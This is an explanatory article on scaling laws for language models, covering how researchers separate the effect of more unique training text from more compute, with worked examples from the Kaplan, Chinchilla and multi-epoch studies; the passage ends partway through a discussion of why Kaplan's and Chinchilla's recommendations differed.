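# Scaling laws that separate more training data from more compute in language models

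## Why data and compute rise together in training

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate how well a language model predicts text to the size of the model, the amount of text in its training corpus, and the amount of computation used in training. Developers use them to plan large training runs from small ones, and forecasters use them to estimate how much better future models will be. Many of the experiments behind these laws trained each model with a single pass through its corpus, so training on more text also took more computation. These experiments cannot show how much of an improvement in prediction came from the new text and how much from the extra training. A smaller group of studies tries to separate the two.

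### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that an English token averages about 0.8 of a word, or four bytes of plain text. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine the probabilities. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives Llama 3.1 405B as an example of scale, with 405 billion parameters and more than 15 trillion tokens of training text.

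At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and assigns a probability to every next token in it. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used batches of about half a million tokens and ran 250,000 steps by default.

The loss measures a model's error. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one twentieth gives 3.0. Researchers average the loss over many tokens and report it in nats per token, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8.

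The loss that matters is the held-out loss, measured on text the model did not train on. Kaplan and colleagues kept back 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens to measure it.

A loss in nats per token depends on how the software cuts text into tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin caution against comparing such scores between models that cut text very differently. Some studies therefore report bits per byte (bpb). Dividing the loss by 0.693 converts nats to bits, and dividing the result by the number of bytes per token gives bpb. At four bytes per token, a loss of 3.0 nats is about 1.08 bpb. The accuracy of the conversion depends on the figure used for bytes per token, which Villalobos and colleagues say could plausibly range from two to five.

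Held-out loss tends to fall along a power law as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c a fitted constant. The exponent, 0.076, sets the rate of improvement. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and multiplying N by ten brings it to about 0.84 of its starting value. Each further doubling buys the same 5%, whatever the starting size, and on a graph with logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line. Many later fits add an irreducible loss, E, a floor that the loss approaches but does not cross, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

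### Overfitting

A model can lower its loss on the training text by learning regularities that also hold in other text, or by memorising passages in the corpus. Only learning regularities helps on held-out text. When memorisation dominates, the model overfits, meaning its training loss keeps falling while its held-out loss starts to rise.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, produced overfitting in a small setting. They trained a model with 300 million parameters over and over on the same 200 million tokens, and its held-out loss fell at first, then rose. Even after they tuned the number of passes for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

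Two common remedies for overfitting are early stopping, which ends training once the held-out loss stops falling, and regularisation, which makes memorising the training data harder. One form of regularisation is weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the parameters during training.

A language model overfits little during a single pass over a corpus without duplicates, because it has not seen each passage before training on it, just as it has not seen held-out text. Overfitting occurs mostly when the model trains on repeated text.

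### Five quantities and two formulas

Five letters are enough to describe a training run. N is the number of parameters. U is the number of unique tokens, each token of the corpus counted once. R is the number of epochs, meaning full passes over the corpus. D is the number of tokens the model processes in all, repeats included, and C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations. They obey two relations:

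D = RU

C ≈ 6ND

The first is a definition. The six in the second comes from the matrix multiplications that make up nearly all of the computation. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, derives it step by step. To turn a token into a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Learning from the token then takes two more matrix products of the same size for each layer. One calculates how the loss would change if the layer's parameters changed, and the other calculates how it would change if the layer's inputs changed, which is needed to correct the layer before. Each takes two operations per parameter, so the total for each token is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per parameter.

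The formula is a good approximation for standard transformers, the usual design of language models, on text of moderate length. It omits the compute used by attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. That compute grows with the length of the passage, but in a model that represents each token by 8,000 numbers, it would exceed the compute for everything else only in passages longer than about 64,000 tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, N should include only the parameters that a token uses.

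Studies also disagree about which parameters to count in N. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, whereas the 2022 study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model counted them. This choice matters in small models. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained a model with 23 million non-embedding parameters, and embeddings made up 53% of its total. The share was 15% in a model with 361 million non-embedding parameters.

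Notation differs between papers. Kaplan and colleagues write D for the size of the corpus, which is U in the notation above, and count processed tokens as batch size times steps. Their default run processed 131 billion tokens from a corpus of 22 billion, nearly six epochs. Kim and colleagues also write D for unique tokens, and E for epochs. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, count only the repetitions after the first pass, so their nine repetitions are ten epochs here.

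### Why a single pass cannot separate them

Put R = 1 into the two formulas. Then D = U, and

C ≈ 6NU

Training a model with N parameters takes 6N operations per token, so at a fixed model size, ten times the text takes exactly ten times the compute. A model of 100 million parameters, for example, uses 600 million operations per token. Multiplying the horizontal axis of its graph of held-out loss against corpus size by 600 million gives the graph of loss against compute. More single-pass runs at that model size therefore cannot separate the effect of data from the effect of compute.

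Muennighoff and colleagues observe that most large language models before their study had been trained for a single epoch. Developers usually increase model size as compute grows. The Chinchilla study concluded that model size and the number of training tokens should each grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a model and a corpus that are each about ten times larger. Under that rule, text grows more slowly than compute, but the two still rise together.

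Researchers can separate data from compute in three ways. They can repeat the text, which raises compute without adding unique text. They can change the model size. A model of 10 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes the same compute as one of 100 million trained on 2 billion. Or they can stop training early, but only if the model may pass over its text many times. Stopping a single pass halfway halves both the data and the compute. With repeated passes, the number of epochs depends on when held-out loss stops improving. For example, if a model reaches its lowest held-out loss after 15 epochs on a corpus of 2 billion tokens and after three on a corpus of 20 billion, the runs process 30 billion and 60 billion tokens, so the text differs tenfold and the compute only twofold.

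### One model, one corpus, ten times the compute

A model with 100 million parameters needs 6 × 10⁸ operations per training token, so one pass over a corpus of 2 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Ten times as much compute could be used for new text, more epochs or a larger model.

| Run | N | U | R | D | C | D/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting run | 100M | 2B | 1 | 2B | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 20 |
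| Ten times the fresh text | 100M | 20B | 1 | 20B | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 200 |
| Ten epochs | 100M | 2B | 10 | 20B | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 200 |
| Ten times the model | 1B | 2B | 1 | 2B | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2 |

The last column gives the number of training tokens per parameter. The starting run has 20, about the ratio that the Chinchilla study recommends.

The fresh-text run and the ten-epoch run have the same number of parameters and process the same number of tokens. With batches of half a million tokens, both take 40,000 steps. They differ only in that the ten-epoch run repeats its text. The ten-epoch run uses the same 2 billion tokens as the starting run and differs from it only in training for longer. It can therefore be compared with either of the other two runs, and Chai and Xiong have named both of these comparison runs.

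The **data-matched baseline** is the same model trained for one epoch on the same unique tokens, which here is the starting run. Comparing the ten-epoch run with this baseline shows whether nine more passes over the corpus, with no new text, are worthwhile.

The **compute-matched baseline** is the same model trained once on D fresh tokens, here the run on 20 billion. The ten-epoch run's loss minus the baseline's is the excess loss of the repeated run, which measures how much fresh text would have helped.

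In a hypothetical example, the starting run reaches a held-out loss of 3.60, the ten-epoch run 3.40 and the fresh-text run 3.30. An ordinary single-pass experiment includes only the first and last runs, so it shows a gain of 0.30 from "scale". The ten-epoch run separates this into 0.20 that more training on the old text could supply and 0.10 that needed new text. At this model size, the split cannot be made by adding the data first and the compute second, because the model cannot learn from an extra 18 billion tokens without using compute to process them.

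The same comparison can be put in tokens. Suppose a single pass over 8 billion fresh tokens would also have reached 3.40. The 18 billion repeated tokens then did the work of 6 billion fresh ones, and each was worth a third of a fresh token on average. Chai and Xiong call this ratio η:

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

Here U_eq is the number of fresh tokens, 8 billion in the example, that gives the same loss in one pass. An η of 1 means that repeated tokens are as useful as new ones, and an η of 0 means that they don't help. η is negative if overfitting raises the repeated run's loss above that of its data-matched baseline.

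It is easy to confuse the benefit of training longer on the same text with the benefit of training on more text. Muennighoff and colleagues give the example of Galactica, a family of models trained for 4.25 epochs, during which the held-out loss fell throughout. That is decent evidence that the extra epochs helped, but it doesn't show how much better the models would have been with 4.25 times as much text, because nobody trained them that way.

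A baseline also has to be a finished run. Training recipes usually make parameter updates smaller towards the planned end of a run, so a snapshot taken 2 billion tokens into the 20-billion-token run is not equivalent to a run planned for 2 billion. Chai and Xiong trained a separate model for each length, and caution that snapshots can give the wrong ranking of the options.

Neither baseline fits the fourth run in the table, the billion-parameter model, because both keep N fixed. That run and the ten-epoch run use the same extra compute on the same corpus, so comparing them tests whether that compute is better used on a larger model or on more epochs.

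### Compute has grown faster than text

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that text on the indexed web grows far more slowly, by 0% to 10% a year, and project that training corpora will approach the whole usable stock of human text around 2028.

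Under the square-root rule, fivefold annual growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year. That is close to the 2.4-fold annual growth in training corpora that Villalobos and colleagues measured from 2010 to 2024, and a stock of text that grows by a tenth a year cannot keep up with it for long. Extending a single-pass curve to a hundred times the compute therefore assumes ten times the text if the model grows by the usual rule, and a hundred times the text if the model stays the same size. The standard formulas do not show when that assumption fails because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes, they take a token budget D as their input and do not distinguish fresh tokens from the same number made by repeating a finite corpus.

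## Experiments that vary corpus size and train to the lowest loss

The oldest way to measure the effect of extra text is to train a model on each of several different-sized subsets of a corpus until its held-out loss stops falling, then plot each run's lowest loss against subset size. The main studies of this kind date from 2017 to 2020. Their models were tiny by current standards and their training recipes are out of date, so their exponents are of historical interest and should not be used as forecasts for today's models. Later studies kept much of the method, including its loose handling of compute.

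### Learning curves before Kaplan

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how held-out error changes with the amount of training data. They worked at Baidu on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and used about 50 years of GPU time. They trained language models that predict whole words on subsets of 0.1% to 40% of the public Billion Word Dataset. For each subset they searched for the model size with the lowest held-out loss, and also tuned batch size and learning rate. The loss fell as U^−0.066, where U is the number of words in the subset, so ten times the text lowered it by 14%. For models that predict one character at a time, the loss fell faster, with an exponent of about −0.094. Two different network designs, both older than the transformer, had nearly the same slope on word prediction.

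The 14% reflects both more text and a larger model, because the best model size grew roughly as U^0.69. A corpus ten times larger therefore came with a model about five times larger, and training it would take about 49 times the compute if both runs took the same number of epochs. But a model of fixed size can stop improving as the data grows. In the speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours.

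Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied corpus and model size independently. Their largest language experiment used WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia. They halved the corpus five times and cut a model of 41 million parameters to a quarter of its size six times, then trained the combinations with identical settings. At the core of their formula is a sum:

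error ≈ a/U^α + b/N^β + c

The first term shrinks with more text, the second shrinks with a larger model, and c is a lower limit on the loss. When Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula to small runs on WikiText-103 and used it to predict the larger ones, the predictions were off by 0.5% on average. But they point out that with a constant number of epochs, compute rises in proportion to the amount of text, so the term for text includes the benefit of the extra training steps.

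### Kaplan's corpus and stopping rule

The best-known study of this design is by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Their corpus, WebText2, contained 20.3 million documents and 16.2 billion words. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three "karma" points, a rough sign that readers found the link useful. The researchers trained models on subsets ranging from the full corpus down to 1/1024 of it, about 22 million tokens.

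To measure the effect of the amount of text, they trained the same model separately on each subset. It had 36 layers and represented each token with 1,280 numbers, giving it about 708 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They stopped each run when its held-out loss no longer fell. They also used dropout, which regularises the network by switching off a random share of its internal values at each training step. The share was 10% for every model and subset, and they did not tune it.

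### Three separate laws

From these and other runs, Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws for corpus size and compute, in the same form as their law for model size, L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076:

L(U) = (U_c / U)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

The constants N_c, U_c and C_c are 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters, 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens and 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. They depend on the tokenization and have no deeper meaning. The compute exponent of 0.050 is a corrected estimate for training at the most compute-efficient batch size. The exponent at the batch size actually used was 0.057. The law for text was tested over the narrowest range, a little over two orders of magnitude in U, compared with six in N and eight in C.

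| Tenfold increase in | Exponent | Condition on the other two | Loss falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 0.076 | Ample text, training close to convergence | 16% |
| Unique tokens, U | 0.095 | Very large model, training until the loss stops falling | 20% |
| Compute, C | 0.050 | Ample text, best model size for the budget | 11% |

The three figures can't be added to give a 47% lower loss from ten times as much of everything, because the sum would count the same gains more than once. More compute lowers the loss only by allowing a larger model or more processed tokens. Under the split that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, ten times the compute allows a model about five times larger and about twice as many tokens. The 11% is therefore the combined gain from those two increases.

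The laws also contradict each other at large scale, as Kaplan and colleagues noticed. Under their recommended split of compute, the number of tokens grows only as C^0.26. If the model never repeats text, the loss can then fall no faster than about C^−0.03 according to the law for text, but it should fall as C^−0.05 according to the law for compute. They estimated that this conflict arises at about 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that their laws must break down by then. They also guessed that the loss at that point, about 1.7 nats per token, might be close to the floor for natural language. Llama 3.1 405B later used about 40 times that much compute, by the formula C ≈ 6ND, and much more text per parameter than the recommended split would have given.

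### The joint law

A single formula covers model size and corpus size together:

L(N, U) = [ (N_c / N)^0.74 + U_c / U ]^0.103

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the constants again, so they differ slightly from those of the separate laws. N_c is 6.4 × 10¹³, U_c is 1.8 × 10¹³, and the exponent for text is 0.103 instead of 0.095. The 0.74 is the ratio of the exponents for model size and text, 0.076/0.103. The second term vanishes with unlimited text, leaving the law for model size, and the first term vanishes with an unlimited model, leaving the law for text. Between these limits, the loss depends mostly on the larger term.

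The worked example above uses a model of 100 million parameters and a corpus of 2 billion tokens. Raising either or both tenfold gives three more cases, and all four lie within the range of sizes that the fit covers.

| N | U | Loss under the joint law | Fall from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100M | 2B | 2.87 | – |
| 100M | 20B | 2.78 | 3% |
| 1B | 2B | 2.64 | 8% |
| 1B | 20B | 2.37 | 17% |

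More text alone lowers the loss by 3%, compared with the 20% that the separate law predicts, because a model this small cannot make much use of it. A larger model alone lowers the loss by 8%. Together they lower it by 17%, more than the sum of the two, because each increase eases a limit on the benefit of the other. From any starting point, raising both tenfold lowers the loss by 16% to 21%, less than the 36% implied by adding the separate laws.

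The same calculation shows how far the 20% holds for the 708-million-parameter model behind the law for text. Under the joint law, increasing the corpus from 220 million to 2.2 billion tokens lowers that model's loss by 18%. The next tenfold increase, to 22 billion, lowers it by 8.5%, and the one after that by 1.5%.

### How fast text must grow with the model

Kaplan and colleagues used the joint law to work out how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting. Their measure is the relative penalty for having a finite corpus:

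δ = L(N, U) / L(N, ∞) − 1

This is broader than the usual sense of overfitting. Every run stops before its held-out loss climbs, and δ is the gap that remains between that lowest point and what unlimited text would have given. Substituting the joint law gives

δ ≈ [ 1 + (N / N_c)^0.74 × U_c / U ]^0.103 − 1

N and U enter only through the ratio N^0.74 / U. To hold the penalty steady, U must therefore grow as N^0.74, which means that a model eight times larger needs about five times the text. Runs that differed only in their random starting point varied by about 0.02, and Kaplan and colleagues took that as the largest acceptable penalty. The rule then becomes

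U ≳ 5,000 × N^0.74

By this rule, a model with 100 million parameters needs about 4 billion unique tokens, and one with a billion parameters needs about 23 billion, roughly the whole of WebText2. The requirement therefore falls from 42 unique tokens per parameter to 23 as the model grows. The rule concerns only overfitting, and Kaplan and colleagues stress that a model that just meets it is usually not the best use of a given amount of compute.

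Two things weaken the rule. First, the exponent depends on the fit used, and the 0.095 from the separate law for text would give a ratio of 0.80. Second, Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite trend. Their best model size grew as U^0.69, so a model eight times larger went with about 20 times the text. One study looked for the best model for each corpus, and the other looked for the corpus that keeps a penalty constant. They also used different networks and regularisation, so it is unclear which of these differences contributes most to the disagreement.

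The fit was also poor for the smallest subset. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, note that later researchers did not adopt the joint formula. Those researchers mostly use a sum of separate terms for model size and tokens plus a floor, the form that Rosenfeld and colleagues had proposed.

### What the law for text leaves free

The runs used to measure L(U) keep the model, dropout and batch size the same for every subset, but the number of steps varies. With batches of half a million tokens, one epoch takes about 40 updates on the smallest subset and about 42,000 on the full corpus, and each run continues until more epochs stop helping. The stopping rule therefore determines how much compute each point on the curve uses.

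Kaplan and colleagues give a rough lower estimate of when a run should stop. They reasoned that training on a finite corpus follows almost the same curve as training on unlimited text until the two losses separate. The estimate is

steps ≳ 2,100 / [ L(N, U) − L(N, ∞) ]^1.32

Training takes longer on a larger corpus because more text narrows the gap in the denominator, and each halving of that gap multiplies the number of steps by about 2.5.

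Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained a transformer of fixed size on subsets of FineWeb, a corpus of web text, ranging from 10 million to 100 million tokens. The held-out loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 epochs. Since the number of processed tokens is the number of epochs times the corpus size (D = RU), ten times the text took between 6 and 16 times as many processed tokens, and compute rose by the same factor because the model size was fixed. So on a graph of lowest loss against corpus size, compute grows roughly in proportion to the text, much as it does in single-pass training. When Yang and colleagues kept the corpus fixed and enlarged the model, the loss reached its minimum after fewer epochs.

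Training each run to its lowest loss shows where more compute stops helping, which a single-pass curve cannot show. Past that point, more epochs on the small subset with the same model and recipe would only raise the loss, so any further improvement needed new text. Processing the new text also took compute, so the law measures the gain from a larger corpus for a developer with compute to spare. The runs include no compute-matched baseline, so they do not show how repeated text compares with new text on a fixed compute budget.

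The conclusion also depends on the training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues did not vary regularisation and warned that better regularisation could change their results, even qualitatively. Stronger regularisation delays overfitting, so it would probably lower the loss more on small subsets, where overfitting is worst, than on large ones, and so flatten the scaling law for text. Kim and colleagues later tuned the recipe for a fixed corpus.

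Another weakness is that the three separate laws have no irreducible loss, the floor that many later fits include. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving it out can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Suppose that ten times the text lowers a loss from 3.0 to 2.4. Without a floor, the exponent is 0.097. With a floor of 1.5, the loss above the floor falls from 1.5 to 0.9, and the exponent is 0.22. Both fits match the data so far, but for the next tenfold increase the first predicts a loss of 1.92 and the second 2.04. The fit with the larger exponent predicts the smaller gain, so exponents from fits with and without a floor are not comparable.

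In 2020 nobody could explain why loss falls as a power of corpus size in the first place. Kaplan and colleagues called the relation mysterious for very large models. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) offers a derivation from two measurable properties of text. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict, and with n preceding tokens the remaining uncertainty above the floor shrinks as n^−γ. Correlations between tokens also weaken with distance, at a rate set by a second exponent, β, so that detecting a dependence between tokens n apart takes a corpus of about n^(2β) tokens. A corpus of U tokens can then teach a model dependences up to a distance of about U^(1/2β). Putting that distance into the first relation gives

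loss above the floor ∝ U^(−γ/2β)

To test this, the researchers measured both exponents on WikiText and trained small transformers on subsets of it. The observed decline was consistent with the predicted exponent, without fitting any further parameters. If the result holds for larger corpora, the slope of the law for text is mainly a property of the language, provided that each model trains long enough to learn all it can from its corpus.

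### Which skills kept improving with more text

A small fall in average loss may hide a large change in a particular skill. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) directly compared the skills of 13 versions of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by guessing hidden words in a passage. Twelve were trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, with three versions for each size. The thirteenth was the publicly available RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion words.

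The models learned most of their grammar from relatively little text. The first test used a small classifier trained to read features such as parts of speech or the roles of words in a sentence from a model's internal values. Models trained on 20 million words achieved about 90% of the attainable improvement, and they learned syntax from somewhat less text than meaning. In the second test, the models had to prefer the grammatical sentence in pairs that differed by a single edit. Models trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and increasing the text to 30 billion words added only 6 points. The models learned subject-verb agreement early but never learned some subtle contrasts in the use of quantifiers.

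Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern on practical language tasks. They trained each model further on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding that includes yes-or-no questions about a passage. Scores on most of the tasks rose fastest after 1 billion words, and almost none levelled off at 30 billion. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning, which asks what a pronoun refers to, also rose noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Zhang and colleagues concluded that grammatical knowledge did not drive the gains at large scale, and suggested that commonsense knowledge might explain part of them.

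*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found a similar delay with the same models. The researchers trained the models on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contained the word "the", then checked which rule each model had adopted. Models pretrained on little text could recognise the grammatical feature but relied on the superficial one. Only RoBERTa-base adopted the grammatical rule with any regularity.

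These comparisons control for even less than the law for text does. For each of the smaller corpora, Warstadt and colleagues tried several model sizes, batch sizes and maximum numbers of steps, including smaller models to prevent overfitting. They stopped runs early and kept the three best models of one size, giving twelve models in all. Model size and compute therefore both vary with the corpus. The commonsense scores rose in the last step, from 1 billion to 30 billion words, but that step introduces more differences, because another team trained RoBERTa-base and added news and general web pages to the books and Wikipedia articles.

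*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, found a different result when it fixed the number of processed tokens at about 34 billion and cut the corpus instead. Training repeated the smallest subset, of 8 million tokens, 4,096 times, and performance on later tasks suffered. With 537 million tokens and 64 repetitions, the harm was slight. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that, within reasonable limits, the number of unique tokens may matter less than the number of training steps. T5 also differs from RoBERTa in its architecture and training task, which could account for some of the discrepancy. But only the T5 experiment held compute constant, so longer training may have produced part of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues found with billions of words.

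## Single-pass experiments over model size and token count

Many scaling studies since 2020 use a corpus too large for any run to finish, so the number of unique tokens U equals the number of training tokens D. The researchers vary model size N and token count D independently, and the runs form a grid. This grid can separate the gain from a larger model from the gain from more tokens, but each additional token still brings both new text and more training.

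### Chinchilla's three estimates

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported the best-known grid of this kind. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens to find how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and tokens. With 10²¹ operations, for example, a developer could train a model of 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens or one of 4 billion parameters on 42 billion.

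One estimate came from training curves. The researchers trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each level of compute, they recorded the model size and token count of the run with the lowest loss.

Another estimate of the best model size in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" came from fixed-compute curves. The researchers trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, giving each model just enough tokens to use up the budget. The smallest models lacked capacity and the largest saw too little text, so the graph of loss against model size had a valley at each budget. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget.

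Finally, they fitted a formula to all the runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. Rosenfeld and colleagues had proposed the same sum of separate terms, but with corpus size in place of processed tokens.

| Estimate | N grows as | D grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
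| Fixed-compute curves | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
| Fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |

All three estimates imply that a developer with ten times the compute should make both the model and the token count about three times larger. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of the extra compute into a larger model.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ operations each. One had 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size their training curves recommended, and it reached a lower loss than the other, which had 4.74 billion, close to Kaplan's recommendation. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%.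 On one collection of web text, its loss was 0.667 bits per byte against 0.691. This was only one pair of large runs, and Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. But the result agrees with the comparison at 10²¹ operations.

### Deriving the compute-optimal split

The formula gives the best split directly. A budget C allows a model with N parameters to train on C/6N tokens, so D can be replaced by C/6N:

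L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β

A larger model makes the second term smaller and the third term larger. At the best size a tiny change in N makes no difference to the loss, so the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side measures how much a small percentage increase in N lowers the loss, and the right side does the same for D. One percent more parameters adds as much compute as one percent more tokens, so at the optimum each should lower the loss by the same amount. If one side were larger, shifting compute towards that variable would lower the loss.

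Substituting D = C/6N once more and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half and the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every scale. If β is smaller than α, the token penalty shrinks more slowly, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute.

### The refit

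The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but their other two estimates, from training curves and fixed-compute curves, imply about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the disagreement to the fitting procedure. They did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 runs from a published graph, reading each run's loss from the colour of its point. They then refitted the formula without five runs that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which it fits badly.

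| Constant | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The main fault was that the fitting software stopped before it had found the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that they had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which triggered the stopping rule too soon. They also rounded β to 0.28 in the paper, which makes the token penalty 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

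The early stop also made the results look far too certain. The original paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on N. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. Their own estimate is 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. Some of the refitted constants are still very uncertain. The standard error of B, for example, is 1,293, more than half its value. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the refit is consistent with an optimal ratio of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

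Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same models. Refitting with three versions of the counts still gave a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Adding a constant to every model's count did more harm, because it changes the counts of small models proportionally more than those of large ones and so distorts α.

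### Ten times the tokens or ten times the parameters

For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the refitted formula gives a model penalty of 0.081 and a token penalty of 0.075. With the floor of 1.817, the predicted loss is 1.974 nats per token.

| Run | N | D | D/N | C | Loss | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's size | 70B | 1.4T | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | – |
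| Ten times the tokens | 70B | 14T | 200 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.931 | 0.043 |
| Ten times the parameters | 700B | 1.4T | 2 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.929 | 0.045 |
| 3.2 times each | 221B | 4.4T | 20 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| Ten times each | 700B | 14T | 20 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 | 0.088 |

More tokens and more parameters help almost equally, as the derivation predicts for a run that starts near the optimum. Splitting the extra compute between them helps more than using it all on one. The result for 700 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens is the least reliable, because the formula is weakest when a model has few tokens per parameter.

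All the gains look small because the floor makes up 92% of the starting loss. Even unlimited tokens would lower the 70-billion-parameter model's loss only to 1.899.

The error in the original fit most affected the estimated benefit of more tokens. With the original, unrounded constants, the formula predicts that ten times the tokens lowers the loss by 0.068 instead of 0.043. A forecaster using the published formula would have overestimated this benefit by about 60%.

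### Why Kaplan's recommendation was different

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update. Training recipes usually raise it during a short warmup and lower it towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on a schedule designed for about 130 billion tokens, so the losses they read off earlier came from unfinished runs, which made short runs look worse than they were.

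In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation and several others with more than 900 runs. They trained models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on two web text datasets, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. They started with a setup close to Kaplan's and changed one feature at a time, measuring the exponent a in N ∝ C^a after each change.

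| Setup | a, OpenWebText2 | a, RefinedWeb | Best D/N, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

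The starting exponent is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues obtained before correcting for their large batches. The correction lowered their exponent to 0.73.

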